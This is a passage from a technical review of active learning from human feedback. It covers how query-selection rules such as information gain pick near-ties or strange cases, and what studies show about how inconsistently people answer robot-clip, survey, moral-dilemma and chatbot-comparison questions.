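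The choice of baseline matters more. Volume removal is easy to beat because of its flaw, and the volunteers never answered randomly chosen questions. The study therefore cannot separate how much information gain made questions easier from how much volume removal made them harder. In the simulations, random selection led to about as many wrong answers as information gain, which suggests that much of the difference was due to volume removal. The study also did not test ensemble disagreement or plain uncertainty sampling.

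The study also could not count people's mistakes, because nobody knew the volunteers' true weights. The ease ratings and the final preference are indirect evidence that people answered more accurately. The final preference shows only which of two movements was better, not whether either was what the person wanted.

### A labeller whose mistakes can be counted

A particle physics study fills part of this gap, because its labels came from a computer program whose errors the researcher could check. In *BFBrain*, Wojcik (2023) trained a neural network to recognise which theories with several Higgs-like fields are physically possible. In a physically possible theory, the energy must have a lowest value, or the vacuum would be unstable. Checking this exactly can be extremely slow, so Wojcik used an approximate labeller that searches from random starting points for a field configuration with negative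 energy and labels the theory stable if it finds none.

With too few starting points, the labeller misses some negative regions and labels unstable theories as stable. Wojcik gave it only five starting points and, for one family of theories where the exact answers are known, checked its labels on the theories that each rule had selected. The labels were scored by F1, which combines the share of "stable" labels that are correct with the share of stable theories that the labeller finds. A perfect score is 1.

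| Selection rule | F1 score of the labels, 5 starting points | F1 score of the trained network, 5 starting points | F1 score of the trained network, 100 starting points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.980 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.60 | 0.877 | 0.978 |
| Variation ratios | 0.62 | 0.877 | 0.977 |
| Random selection | not reported | 0.855 | 0.942 |

The variation ratios rule runs the network many times with random parts switched off and selects the cases where the classifications are most divided. The labeller never calls a stable theory unstable, so all its mistakes are unstable theories labelled "stable". An F1 score of 0.60 therefore means that roughly 57% of its "stable" labels were wrong, compared with about 23% for a score of 0.87.

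Wojcik suggests that the entropy rule and variation ratios select theories close to the boundary between stable and unstable. An unstable theory near that boundary has negative energy only in a tiny region, which a short search will probably miss. Information gain tends to select theories further from the boundary, where the network's predictions vary but a label should resolve the uncertainty. With 20 starting points instead of five, all three rules had almost perfect labels and performed about equally well.

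In the other two families of theories that Wojcik tested, information gain also did best with the weakest labeller, but by smaller margins. In one, the entropy rule did no better than random selection (0.831 against 0.832).

This supports the general argument, because the rule steered away from cases that the labeller often got wrong, even though nobody had told the program how the labeller made its mistakes. But the rule worked because the labeller's errors were concentrated near the boundary, where the network's own predictions were close to 50%. People's errors on near-ties follow that pattern, though their errors on strange cases may not.

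### The answer model decides which questions count as hard

A program cannot observe how uncertain a person will be about a question before asking it, so it calculates this second term from its answer model. Information gain therefore avoids only the questions that the model predicts will be hard. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that the accuracy of this model limits their method. In 1992, MacKay had raised the broader concern that all his criteria assume the truth is among the hypotheses under consideration, and he thought this might be ["their main weakness"].

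The models that Canal and colleagues use for food comparisons show how much depends on this choice. In all of them, the chance of each answer is a logistic function of the difference between the two squared distances from the person's ideal, multiplied by a reliability number. For two speeds, that difference is twice the gap between the speeds times the distance from their midpoint to the ideal. Canal and colleagues consider three ways to set the reliability, and each would have the kitchen robot ask something different:

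- If reliability is constant, a wider gap always makes the question easier, and the robot should ask about 0 or 10.
- If reliability is divided by the gap, the gap cancels out. The question about 4.9 or 5.1 is then exactly as easy as the one about 0 or 10.
- If reliability decays exponentially with the gap, questions are easiest at a gap of 0.5 in Canal and colleagues' version. The robot should ask about 4.75 or 5.25, and the answer to 0 or 10 would be a coin flip.

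Maximizing information gain can still work when the model is somewhat wrong. In one simulation by Canal and colleagues, the programs assumed the third rule, but the answers followed the second and had a different type of noise. All the estimates became less accurate, but information gain and the two strategies derived from it still did better than random selection and two older methods.

But the advantage over uncertainty sampling disappears if the program models people as equally likely to err on every question. Suppose it sets the owner's error rate at 12%. The second term is then 0.53 bits for every question, so only the first term affects the ranking, and maximizing information gain becomes uncertainty sampling over the program's averaged predictions. Houlsby and colleagues note the same about the original use of maximum entropy sampling, which was to choose measurements whose noise is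 the same everywhere.

If the robot offers a choice between 1 and 7 metres per second, the midpoint is 4, so 40% of the possible owners prefer the slower speed and 60% the faster one. Under the logistic model, this question yields 0.73 bits, about 100 times as much as a choice between 4.9 and 5.1. With a 12% error rate on every question, it yields 0.45 bits, slightly less than the 0.47 from the choice between 4.9 and 5.1, because its split is uneven, so the robot would again ask the owner to choose between two speeds that nobody can tell apart.

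## Why do some rules ask about strange cases that people cannot judge?

The best-known example of a program asking about strange cases is Lang and Baum's 1992 handwriting experiment. *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997) describes a typical query as a random-looking blur midway between a 5 and a 7. People answered so inconsistently that the experiment failed.

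The program needed these blurs because of the way it learned. Each hidden unit in its network draws a flat boundary through the space of possible images and registers which side an image is on. Baum and Lang, in *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries*, explain how to find such a boundary:

1. Take two images with different labels, such as a 5 and a 7. At least one boundary must cross the straight line between them.
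2. Construct the image halfway along that line, which is the pixel-by-pixel average of the two, and ask what it is.
3. If the answer is "5", the search continues between the midpoint and the 7. If the answer is "7", it continues in the other half.
4. Repeat the halving. Ten answers narrow the crossing point down to about a thousandth of the original distance.
5. Nudge that point in various directions and search again for more points on the same boundary. With n pixels, n points are enough to calculate where the boundary lies.

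A 16-by-16-pixel image has 256 inputs. At ten questions per point, one hidden unit would take about 2,560 questions, nearly all of them about images very close to a boundary.

The method worked well when a formula supplied the answers, because a formula can label any point. Baum and Lang had tested it on artificial networks with 200 inputs and 200 hidden units, and in each of five trials it found at least 197 of the units. But a person looking at the average of a 5 and a 7 sees two faint characters on top of each other. The image is both close to a boundary and unlike anything the person has read. Angluin and colleagues add that people are usually inconsistent about exactly where a category ends.

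Searching by halves is also sensitive to mistakes. Suppose the true boundary is 40% of the way from the 5 to the 7, and the person wrongly calls the first midpoint a "5". The program discards the half that contains the boundary, so the search ends at 50% even if every later answer is right. Small errors can also tilt the whole estimated boundary, because the nudged points lie close together. In two dimensions, if two points are 0.01 apart and one is off by 0.01 at right angles to the boundary, the line through them tilts by 45 degrees.

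### Learning with unreliable answers near a boundary

The failure led learning theorists to ask what a program can still learn when some answers are wrong or missing. *Learning with unreliable boundary queries* (Blum, Chalasani and colleagues, 1995) assumes that people may answer wrongly near the boundary of a category, but that typical examples do not come from that region.

A search along a single line shows why this assumption helps. If the true boundary is at 40% and answers are unreliable only between 35% and 45%, the search must end in that zone, because every answer outside it is correct. The program may misplace the boundary slightly, but it won't misclassify any typical examples, because none lie in that zone. The tilting problem makes this harder in many dimensions, but Blum and colleagues extended one of Baum's algorithms to learn categories with two flat boundaries, such as "movements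 below a certain speed and beyond a certain distance from the vase".

Angluin and colleagues let an imaginary adversary pick the items that the person cannot handle, so they make no assumption about where the bad answers fall. Asking about the same item again brings the same response. In one version the person says "I don't know" about those items, and in the other they give a wrong answer. The program can also propose a complete rule, and if the rule is wrong, the program receives a genuine counterexample.

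Under both versions, a program can efficiently learn rules that list alternative combinations of features, such as "slow and quiet, or far from the vase". But it can need many more questions when people answer wrongly than when they say "I don't know". For one family of categories, the first number grows faster than any polynomial in the second. "I don't know" answers also allow a more lenient definition of success. Angluin and colleagues reason that if a person cannot tell whether a blur is a 5 or a 7, it does not matter how the program classifies it.

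These guarantees help less with strange cases than with blurry boundaries. Blum and colleagues assume that answers are correct away from the boundary. Angluin and colleagues allow a running time that grows with the number of items that get a bad answer. That number is enormous for constructed images, because there are about 10^77 black-and-white images of 16 by 16 pixels and almost all of them look like static.

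### Why uncertainty grows away from the data

The handwriting program queried strange images because it was searching for a boundary. A program that maximizes information gain can query them even when no boundary is nearby, because it can learn the most where it has the least data.

*Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a program measures an unknown curve but only needs its height between 0 and 1. In the program's model, nearby points have similar heights and distant points are unrelated. With the paper's settings, a first measurement at any location yields 0.5 bits of information about the curve. A second measurement in the same place yields 0.29 bits, but one 10 units away yields another 0.5, so the rule selects the more distant point. Ten measurements at 10, 20 and so on up to 100 yield 5 bits, almost none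 of it about the stretch between 0 and 1. Bickford Smith and colleagues prove that, as such measurements become more numerous and more distant, the information about the whole curve grows without limit while the information about that stretch falls to zero.

People and the program often lack experience with the same situations, because both have learned from ordinary life. A household robot's recordings show plates carried in the usual ways, which are also the ways its owner has seen. The logistic choice model does not account for this inexperience. For example, the earlier question about a path that saves 5 units of time and loses 4.9 of safety, with three equally likely weights on safety, had an information gain of 0.40 bits. If both differences are ten times as large, the gain rises to 0.70 bits because the model now predicts that most of the possible owners have a strong preference, even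 though nobody may ever have faced a tradeoff of that size.

A program that constructs its queries can keep going in this direction until it reaches whatever limits its designers set, while a program that chooses from a pool can go only as far as the strangest item in it. Large pools still contain very strange items. If a feature follows a normal distribution, the highest value in a pool of 100 is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and in a pool of 100,000 it is about 4.4.

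Bickford Smith and colleagues tested the effect of pool size on a simple classification problem with two features. As the pool grew, selecting items by information gain led to less accurate predictions, and with 100,000 items it did far worse than random selection. The labels came from the same source for ordinary and extreme items, so the damage came from asking about irrelevant cases. If people supply the labels, unreliable answers could make the predictions even worse.

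Their remedy is to measure information about predictions instead of parameters. For each candidate query, the program calculates how much the answer should reduce its uncertainty about a typical case it will have to predict, then averages over many such cases. A measurement of the curve at 10 would score almost zero. MacKay had proposed a similar measure for a fixed set of cases in *Information-based objective functions for active data selection*. The new rule's advantage was greatest in a test with handwritten digits, where the task was to tell 1s from 7s but the pool contained all ten digits. The rule also did well when the researchers drew the "typical" cases from the pool.

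This rule should also make questions more familiar to people, but only as a side effect, because it accounts for which cases are common and not for what the person knows. It also has a weakness where safety matters, since a rare disaster contributes very little to an average over typical cases. *Prioritized training on points that are learnable* (2021) argues more generally that a point from a sparse region is not necessarily worth learning, because it is unlikely to come up when the model is in use.

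### Outliers in a pool of real questions

Even a pool of only real questions can contain many bad choices. In *Mind Your Outliers!*, Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021) tested eight selection methods on visual question answering, in which a program answers questions about photographs. The methods included uncertainty sampling, information gain and rules for choosing varied questions. None reliably beat random selection, and some did worse. The tests covered five models and four datasets, with pools of about 4,000 to 900,000 questions. Each model started with 5% to 50% of the pool and then received another 10% at a time.

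To find out why, Karamcheti and colleagues trained a model on a whole pool of questions and tracked its confidence in the correct answers. Its confidence stayed low throughout training for 25% to 30% of the questions. The selection methods picked questions like these first and picked easier ones only when few of these were left.

Karamcheti and colleagues then looked at 100 of these questions from each of the two largest datasets. In one dataset, all 100 required the model to read text in the photograph or use outside knowledge, as in "What does the symbol on the blanket mean?" In the other, the questions either needed several steps of reasoning or were ambiguous, such as "What is on the shelf?" when the shelf held several things. Karamcheti and colleagues call such groups collective outliers because each question looks normal by itself.

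Removing half of the pool, mostly outliers, made the selection methods two to three times as efficient as random selection. Removing a quarter or a tenth helped less. This is strong evidence that the outliers caused the failure, but the fix is impractical because identifying the outliers required the answers to every question in the pool.

The answers came from existing datasets, so the study shows that the outliers were hard for models, but not whether they were hard for people. Most people can read a word on the side of a car, but the question about the shelf has no single right answer, even for a person. A selection rule that uses only the model's uncertainty cannot distinguish between these two questions.

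### Keeping constructed questions realistic

In *Active Learning via Membership Query Synthesis*, a real annotator judged the sentiment of artificially constructed sentences, and the method could outperform other selection strategies for the same annotation time. *Active Learning with Multiple Views* (2011) was therefore too pessimistic about text when it predicted that constructed queries would very probably be meaningless to people in text and speech as well as in handwriting.

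For robots and other systems that act, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, proposed a method called ReQueST. It shows a person imaginary behaviour and asks for a label on each step: good, unsafe or neutral. The program first learns from recorded behaviour how its environment works. This gives it a model p that estimates how likely any sequence of events, τ, would be. It then constructs the sequence that maximizes

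J(τ) + λ log p(τ).

J is a score for how useful the query should be, and λ sets the importance of realism. With λ = 0, the program can construct impossible events. As λ increases, the queries become more realistic.

Reddy and colleagues use four versions of J in turn. In a car-racing game, they produced these queries:

| What the rule seeks | What the constructed clip showed |
|---|---|
| Disagreement within an ensemble of reward models | The car drives to the edge of the road and slows down |
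| High predicted reward | The car follows the road and takes a turn |
| Low predicted reward | The car leaves the road as fast as it can |
| Novelty compared with earlier queries | The car stays still |

The clip of a stationary car was novel because the recordings mostly showed the car moving. In this game, leaving out the low-reward queries did the most harm, since unsafe driving was otherwise rare in the data.

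The best value of λ varied between tasks. For car racing, the program did best when it could construct only sequences that were possible according to its model. Without that restriction, the clips were incomprehensible even when λ was high. For recognising handwritten digits, an intermediate value was best when the program had to generalise from 5–9 to 0–4. In a navigation task, the program needed λ = 0 to succeed, but Reddy and colleagues had designed the task that way as a check.

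All the users in these experiments were simulations that labelled each step with the true reward function. They could not be confused, so the experiments did not test how much realism helps a person to answer. The car-racing result shows only that the program learned more from realistic queries, even though the simulated user labelled unrealistic ones just as accurately.

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, tried ReQueST with real people. The task was to collect three apples in a simulated 3D arena, and one version also required not falling off the edge. Contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena to provide data for the model of the environment. They spent another 10 hours judging constructed clips by drawing a curve of how well each moment was going. The clips had to be high quality for these judgments to be meaningful.

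The resulting program typically collected two of the three apples. A standard reinforcement learning program collected all three, but it fell off the edge more than 900 times while learning. Training with ReQueST involved between a twentieth and a third as many falls, all by the contractors while exploring.

The study shows that people can follow constructed clips if they are realistic enough. It is weaker evidence that people can judge unfamiliar situations, because the contractors had instructions on what to reward (getting closer to an apple) and what to penalise (being near the edge), so they did not have to work out what they valued.

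### The case for strange questions

A program that asks only about ordinary cases may never learn some things. Reddy and colleagues illustrate this with the trolley problem, in which a train is heading towards several people and the driver can divert it towards one person. Suppose the program doesn't know whether the driver wants to minimise the number of people harmed or refuses to harm anyone by diverting the train. Either kind of driver would do the same thing if one track were empty, or if the current track had fewer people on it than the other.

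Each answer to a question about an ordinary situation is equally likely under both hypotheses, as it is when a query offers two identical options. Even a million such questions would not help the program tell the two hypotheses apart. To do that, it has to ask about the case with several people on one track and one on the other.

The navigation task shows how much this can matter. The program had to reach a goal and avoid a trap. In training it started near the goal and rarely came near the trap, but in the test it started beside the trap. For two comparison programs, people judged only behaviour the programs had produced in training. These programs learned to recognise none of the unsafe positions, never completed the task in the test and often got caught in the trap. ReQueST could have people judge any position on the map. It learned to recognise every unsafe position and never entered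 the trap.

Strange questions also exposed a mistake in what the program had learned. The demonstrations moved up and to the right, towards the goal, so the program at first predicted even higher rewards past the goal in the same direction. Its first high-reward queries were therefore in the far corner of the map. The simulated user labelled them neutral, which corrected the error before the program had acted on it.

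The benefit depends on whether the program will be used in situations that differ from its training. When Reddy and colleagues tested the digit and navigation programs under the same conditions as training, ReQueST did no better than the comparison programs and sometimes did worse.

The value of a strange question also depends on whether the person can answer it. The position of a trap may be new to the program, but it is obvious to anyone who can see the map. The trolley problem is hard for people too, although even an unreliable answer may be useful when the stakes are high.

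A realistic clip can make some hard questions easy by showing the outcome. The owner of the kitchen robot may not know whether plates stacked on its forearm would stay there, but would immediately reject a clip in which they smash. But the clip has to be accurate, and the model that generates it has little data about strange events. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where a safe state is very close to a disastrous one. They suggest letting the model learn from dropped plastic cups and hoping that it generalises. If it does not, the clip may show the cup surviving the fall, and the owner will approve.

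## How much less reliable are people on hard comparisons?

Bıyık and colleagues could not count their volunteers' mistakes, but other researchers have found ways to assess how reliable people's answers are. Some give people a goal and check their choices against a formula, and some ask the same question twice. Survey researchers often use thousands of choices to estimate how closely people's answers follow a stable set of preferences.

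### Robot clips with a known right answer

Mu and colleagues showed people pairs of clips from simulated walking and running tasks, and found that their choices matched the task's programmed reward less often as the difference in reward between the clips shrank. The labellers were told what the robot was supposed to do, and judged 60 pairs of 1.5-second clips at each of several differences in reward. In one task, a "cheetah" had to run as fast as possible, and if the speeds looked similar, the labeller had to pick the clip in which it travelled further. In another, a walker had to stand upright, and speed mattered only if both robots were upright or neither was.

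The labellers were the researchers themselves, who knew the tasks well, so other people would probably make more mistakes. Sixty answers also give only a rough estimate. If the true match rate is 75%, the measured rate can easily fall between 64% and 86%. But the experiment does isolate one source of error, because the instructions fixed the goal and the labellers did not have to work out what they valued. They only had to see which robot was doing better, and they often could not tell when the difference was small.

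The same labellers also judged queries produced by different selection methods, giving 20 answers in each of three runs per method. Their answers matched the programmed reward more often on queries from Mu and colleagues' method, which tries to pair distinct behaviours, than on those from three existing methods.

Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, ran into the problem when they replaced simulated answers with human ones. They selected queries by ensemble disagreement, and they report that such queries "often look identical to humans". Two clips might differ only slightly in the positions of the robot's joints, so they drew more of the queries at random and let people skip any they could not judge.

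With those changes, people skipped fairly few queries and answered most of the rest correctly. One expert did all four tasks, and three more people with experience in robot learning did only the task in which an arm had to reach a target. Each person answered 48 queries for each of two programs. The learned behaviour got worse when fewer than about 75% of a person's answers agreed with the true reward, which is the accuracy that the logistic model predicts for an advantage of 1.1. This threshold comes from four people, and a rate of 75% measured on 48 answers is uncertain by about 12 percentage points either way. The remark about identical-looking clips is an informal observation, but it comes from people who had chosen ensemble disagreement for their own system and had no reason to exaggerate its faults.

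### Why survey designers wanted options of equal appeal

Survey researchers had encountered near-ties decades earlier, and many deliberately sought out such questions. In a discrete choice experiment, a researcher describes products, treatments or policies by a few attributes, asks people to choose between them, and uses the choices to estimate how much weight people give each attribute. Every respondent costs money, so a good design produces precise estimates from few people.

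*The Importance of Utility Balance in Efficient Choice Designs* (Huber and Zwerina, 1996) argues for "utility balance", which means offering options that appeal to people about equally. Designers had traditionally planned their questions as if every weight were zero, so that no option could be better than another. But researchers usually have some idea of the weights. In a study of phone plans, for example, they know that people like low prices and will always choose a plan that is both cheaper and better. Huber and Zwerina used such prior guesses to match the options more evenly, by swapping or relabelling the levels of the attributes. They calculated that, for the five designs they tried, this reduces the number of respondents needed for a given precision by 10% to 50%. The reduction was smaller, but still substantial, when the guesses were badly wrong.

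The formula for Fisher information, p(1 − p)x², explains the saving. Balancing the options raises p(1 − p). Huber and Zwerina weighed balance against other design principles, including "minimal overlap", the principle that options should rarely share the same level of an attribute, which keeps x large. The resulting near-ties are mostly those in which large differences cancel. These are the most informative questions in theory and the hardest for respondents to answer.

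The calculation assumes that people answer balanced questions as consistently as any others, and the saving depends heavily on this. In the logistic model, consistency is the number that multiplies the difference in value. Near a tie, the information in an answer about people's relative preferences is proportional to the square of that number. A 10% saving therefore disappears if balanced questions make people 5% less consistent, and a 50% saving disappears if they make people 29% less consistent. (The marketing researchers Hauser and Toubia raised a separate objection, that choosing balanced questions can bias the estimates.)

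### A randomized trial with 3,320 people

Jonker, Donkers and colleagues (2018) measured how much the way a question is built affects the consistency of people's answers. In *Attribute level overlap (and color coding) can reduce task complexity*, they randomly assigned 3,320 Dutch adults from an online panel to one of five versions of a health survey.

In each version, people answered 21 questions about which of two states of health they would prefer. Each state had a level from 1 (no problems) to 5 (the worst) for mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety. In two versions, the two states did not have to share any levels. In the other three, they were identical on three of the five attributes, so people had only two differences to weigh. Jonker and colleagues call this overlap. For example, both states might involve no trouble walking, slight trouble washing and moderate anxiety,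 while one had worse pain and the other interfered more with work. Some versions also used colour, either darker shades of purple for worse problems or highlighting for the attributes that differed.

To measure consistency, they fitted one model to everyone's choices and let the number that multiplies the difference in value between the options vary by version. People were assigned to versions at random, so the groups should have had similar preferences on average. A higher number therefore means that people's choices followed their preferences more closely.

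| Version of the survey | Dropped out during the choices | Consistency (average of versions = 1) | "I could easily choose", from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overlap, no colour | 13.7% | 0.75 | 3.9 |
| No overlap, purple shading | 9.8% | 0.76 | 4.1 |
| Overlap, no colour | 9.6% | 1.00 | 4.4 |
| Overlap, differences highlighted | 8.2% | 1.23 | 4.2 |
| Overlap, purple shading | 7.3% | 1.25 | 4.4 |

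Overlap alone raised consistency by 33% and cut dropout by 30%. Overlap with colour raised consistency by 64% to 67% and cut dropout by 40% to 47%. Colour alone also cut dropout but did not make choices more consistent. If people choose the better of two states 88% of the time with overlap alone, the model predicts that, for the same difference in value, they would do so 82% of the time without overlap and 92% of the time with overlap and purple shading.

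People answered better when the options overlapped, which makes them more similar. Shubatt and Yang's theory predicts this for options whose attributes people can read. But similar robot clips, which have no labels to read, were harder to judge.

The harder questions also changed what people seemed to want. Without overlap, respondents gave more weight to the first and last attributes on the list, probably because those got the most attention. Their first three answers were also 17% to 20% less consistent than their average, which suggests they needed practice. Jonker and colleagues found no practice effect and no sign of fatigue in the versions with overlap.

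The last column of the table shows that people's reports of how easy a question is can miss differences in how consistently they answer it. That is a reason for caution about studies that rely on such reports, as the 2019 robot study did. People found it equally easy to choose with overlap alone and with overlap and purple shading, although the shading made them 25% more consistent.

Jonker and colleagues did not measure whether overlap made the final estimates more precise. When three attributes are identical in a question, the answer gives no direct information about how people weigh those three. The researchers expect the gain in consistency to make up for some of this loss, but they suspect that overlapping three attributes out of five is too much. A rough calculation is consistent with this. If each attribute differs in only two questions out of five, overlap leaves about 40% of the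 information about it. With overlap alone, the 33% gain in consistency multiplies that by at most 1.8, to about 71%. With overlap and colour, the 67% gain multiplies it by up to 2.8, to about 111%. Overlap alone may therefore reduce precision somewhat, while overlap with colour may maintain it, and both keep more people in the survey.

The trial varied how many attributes differed, not how close the options were in value, so it does not test utility balance directly. But it does show that the assumption behind the 10% to 50% saving is risky. People were 25% less consistent without overlap than with it, and 40% less consistent than with both overlap and purple shading. If balanced questions reduced consistency by that much, most or all of the saving would be lost.

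### Asking the same moral question again

Moral questions have no formula for the right answer, so researchers ask the same question more than once and check whether the answers agree. The agreement rate understates how often a person chooses the better option. If someone chooses it 88% of the time, two independent answers will agree only 79% of the time, because either one can be wrong.

Boerstler and colleagues repeated dilemmas over ten sessions in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024). Each dilemma described two patients who needed a kidney and asked who should get the only one available. Across their studies, people gave different answers to the same controversial dilemma around 10% to 18% of the time. Answers were less stable when the two patients' estimated priority scores were closer together, and people took longer to give the answers that turned out to be unstable. Each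 study had fewer than 50 participants.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a larger version in *Moral Change or Noise?*. Of 1,410 participants, they analysed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three sessions, typically about two days apart. Each session had 60 comparisons. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the order of the features and the position of the patients shuffled so that people would not recognise the repeats.

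The six pairs differed in how many tradeoffs they involved. In one of the simplest, one patient stood to gain 15 years of life and the other 10, but the first was worse on all seven other features, such as time on the waiting list and risk of rejecting the kidney. In a harder pair, the patients were the same on four features. One did not drink and had no criminal record, while the other drank one drink a day and had a record of two serious crimes, but had three dependent children and a healthier weight. The hardest pairs differed on all eight features, with four favouring each patient.

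On average, people departed from their own most common answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and significantly more often when there were more tradeoffs. A rate of 20% is closer to guessing than it sounds, because someone who answered by tossing a coin would depart from their most common answer only 34% of the time over six presentations and 38% over ten. These rates are below 50% because whichever side comes up more often counts as the most common answer.

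Keswani and colleagues also estimated each person's weights from the other comparisons and used them to estimate how close each repeated pair was to a tie for that person. People's answers were less stable on pairs closer to a tie. Part of this link may come from differences between people rather than between questions. Someone who answers carelessly will appear to have small weights, so every pair will look like a near-tie for that person, and their repeated answers will also be unstable.

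The design also cannot separate the effect of tradeoffs from the effect of closeness in value. A patient who is worse on seven features out of eight will usually lose clearly, so the pairs with few tradeoffs were also the furthest from a tie. People still wavered on the pair with four identical features, despite the overlap, because two good reasons to choose one patient conflicted with two good reasons to choose the other.

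In both studies, the pairs that participants disagreed on were also the pairs on which individuals changed their own answers. In language-model training, the same person rarely judges a pair twice, and researchers commonly use disagreement between annotators as a sign of difficulty instead. These results give some support to that shortcut.

### Comparing chatbot responses

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports one of the few repeat tests on chatbot responses. Ten people compared pairs of responses on a five-point scale that ran from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better", and repeated 75 of the comparisons three days later.

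| First judgment | Same response preferred three days later | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Both together | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

If the two answers are independent and the person's preference does not change, these rates imply that people chose the response they really preferred about 71% of the time when the difference seemed slight and 85% when it seemed large. These percentages correspond to advantages of 0.9 and 1.7 in the logistic model. The true figures may be somewhat higher, because changing from "slightly better" to "about the same" also counts as failing to prefer the same response.

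The gap between the two rows is in the expected direction but is not statistically reliable, because the difference of 15 percentage points has a margin of error of about 22 in samples this small. The overall level of inconsistency is more striking, since about a quarter of "much better" judgments had changed three days later. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tests its models only on the "much better" comparisons. This makes the test cleaner but leaves out the close pairs that many selection rules would ask about.

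Larger datasets rarely ask the same person a question twice, so researchers look at whether different people agree. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a large collection of comparisons between chatbot responses, annotators also graded the strength of each preference. They were told to choose "much better" if, for example, one response was entirely correct and the other contained a major mistake, and "better" if both were correct but one was significantly clearer. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) sets aside one annotator's judgment of each pair and tests whether the strength of the others' preferences predicts which response that annotator chose. The results support using strength as a sign of how much people will agree, but they do not show that a preference graded 2 is twice as strong as one graded 1, or what probability of agreement each grade corresponds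 to.

Setting one annotator aside is essential. When the same paper instead reused the judgments that produced the overall label, agreement was 100% at every strength, because it was comparing the judgments with themselves.

### Mistakes, indifference and changes of mind

Someone who thinks two patients have equal claims to a kidney may pick one on Monday and the other on Wednesday without any lapse of judgment, because the survey requires a choice and neither answer is wrong. The logistic model assigns each option the same 50% probability for this person as for someone who has a strong preference but cannot tell which option satisfies it. Unstable answers near a tie are therefore weak evidence of poor judgment, and the kidney studies alone cannot show how much of the instability was error.

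The robot clips provide better evidence, because the programmed reward determines which clip was better even when the difference was too small for the labellers to see. The health survey also provides some evidence. Its three versions with overlap used the same design and differed only in their colours. Colour raised consistency by 23% to 25%, although it added nothing to the description of either state of health. At least some of the inconsistency must therefore have come from trouble reading or comparing the options, rather than from indifference.

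People also change their minds, sometimes because of the question. In the interviews about kidney allocation in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), four participants changed their view of whether a feature was relevant while reasoning about it. Two changed their minds about the relevance of dependent children when the interviewer asked for their reasons. A third came to treat the hours a patient could work as a sign of quality of life after the transplant. Treating either the earlier or the later answer as an error would miss the change of mind.

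Researchers can rarely tell from choices alone which of these has happened. Many of the more stable participants in Keswani and colleagues' study relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered most to them, or they may have got tired and taken a shortcut. A program designed to learn their considered view should rely on the later answers in the first case and the earlier ones in the second.

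Some answers may not express any preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, borrow the term "non-attitude" from survey research for an answer people give only because someone asked. They examined PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot responses from 1 to 100, and found 44 cases where one person's scores for an identical response to an identical prompt differed by at least 15 points. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

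Ghafouri and colleagues classify 57% of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 32% as "constructed preferences", which people form on the spot from what seems important at the time. For example, one person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 once and 54 another time, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. These percentages describe only cases that were already inconsistent. They also depend on Ghafouri and colleagues' judgment of whether the content gave people anything to have a preference about. As one would expect, they classified every inconsistency over a generic greeting as a non-attitude.

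A second dataset, PluriHarms, shows the effect of wording on people's scores for how harmful a prompt is, from 0 to 100. The same person's scores for similar prompts differed by at least 15 points in 35.7% of cases, but that figure includes prompts that differed in how harmful they were. For prompts with the same meaning but different wording, the scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 in 17%. One person scored a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 and a reworded version of the same request at 0. Indifference cannot explain this difference, because someone who understood both requests would have had no reason to score them differently.

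## Can a learner make up for unreliable answers by repeating questions or noticing hesitation?

Repeating a question can correct careless mistakes, but when two options are nearly tied it takes hundreds or thousands of answers, and it cannot correct a mistake that the person makes every time. Detecting hesitation can take less effort. A program can do this by letting people decline to answer or by measuring how long they take.

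Suppose the kitchen robot is trying to find the highest speed that its owner will accept, somewhere between 0 and 10 metres per second, and the true limit is 4.5. It can halve the range with each question, first asking whether 5 is too fast and then, depending on the answer, whether 2.5 or 7.5 is. If the owner never made a mistake, the robot could locate the limit to within 1% of the range with seven answers, whereas it would need on the order of 100 if it asked about random speeds. But as with Baum and Lang's handwriting search, a single mistake can spoil the result. If the owner wrongly accepts 5 metres per second, the robot permanently rules out the true limit.

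Mistakes also become more likely as the search approaches the limit. If the advantage of the right answer equals the difference between the speed and the limit, then under the logistic model the owner has a 62% chance of answering correctly at 5 metres per second, 88% at 2.5, 68% at 3.75 and 53% at 4.375. The chance that all four answers are right is 20%.

### Discarding possibilities more slowly

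Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford (2006), in *Agnostic Active Learning*, call most active learning strategies "noise seeking", because the search for the best line between two categories often leads to the examples with the least reliable labels. Their algorithm, A², never discards a possibility because of a single answer. For the robot, it would work like this:

1. List every speed limit that is still possible, and find the speeds on which these limits disagree. If the limit could be anywhere from 3 to 7, they disagree about speeds between 3 and 7.
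2. Draw speeds from that range at random, as often as they come up in practice, and ask about them.
3. For each possible limit, calculate a lower and an upper bound on the share of answers that it gets wrong.
4. Discard a limit only if its lower bound is above some other limit's upper bound.
5. When the range of disagreement has halved, start again with the smaller range.

Suppose one limit's error rate on the answers is between 30% and 50%. If another limit's error rate is between 10% and 25%, the robot discards the first. If the second limit's error rate is instead between 15% and 35%, the ranges overlap, so the robot keeps both limits and asks more questions.

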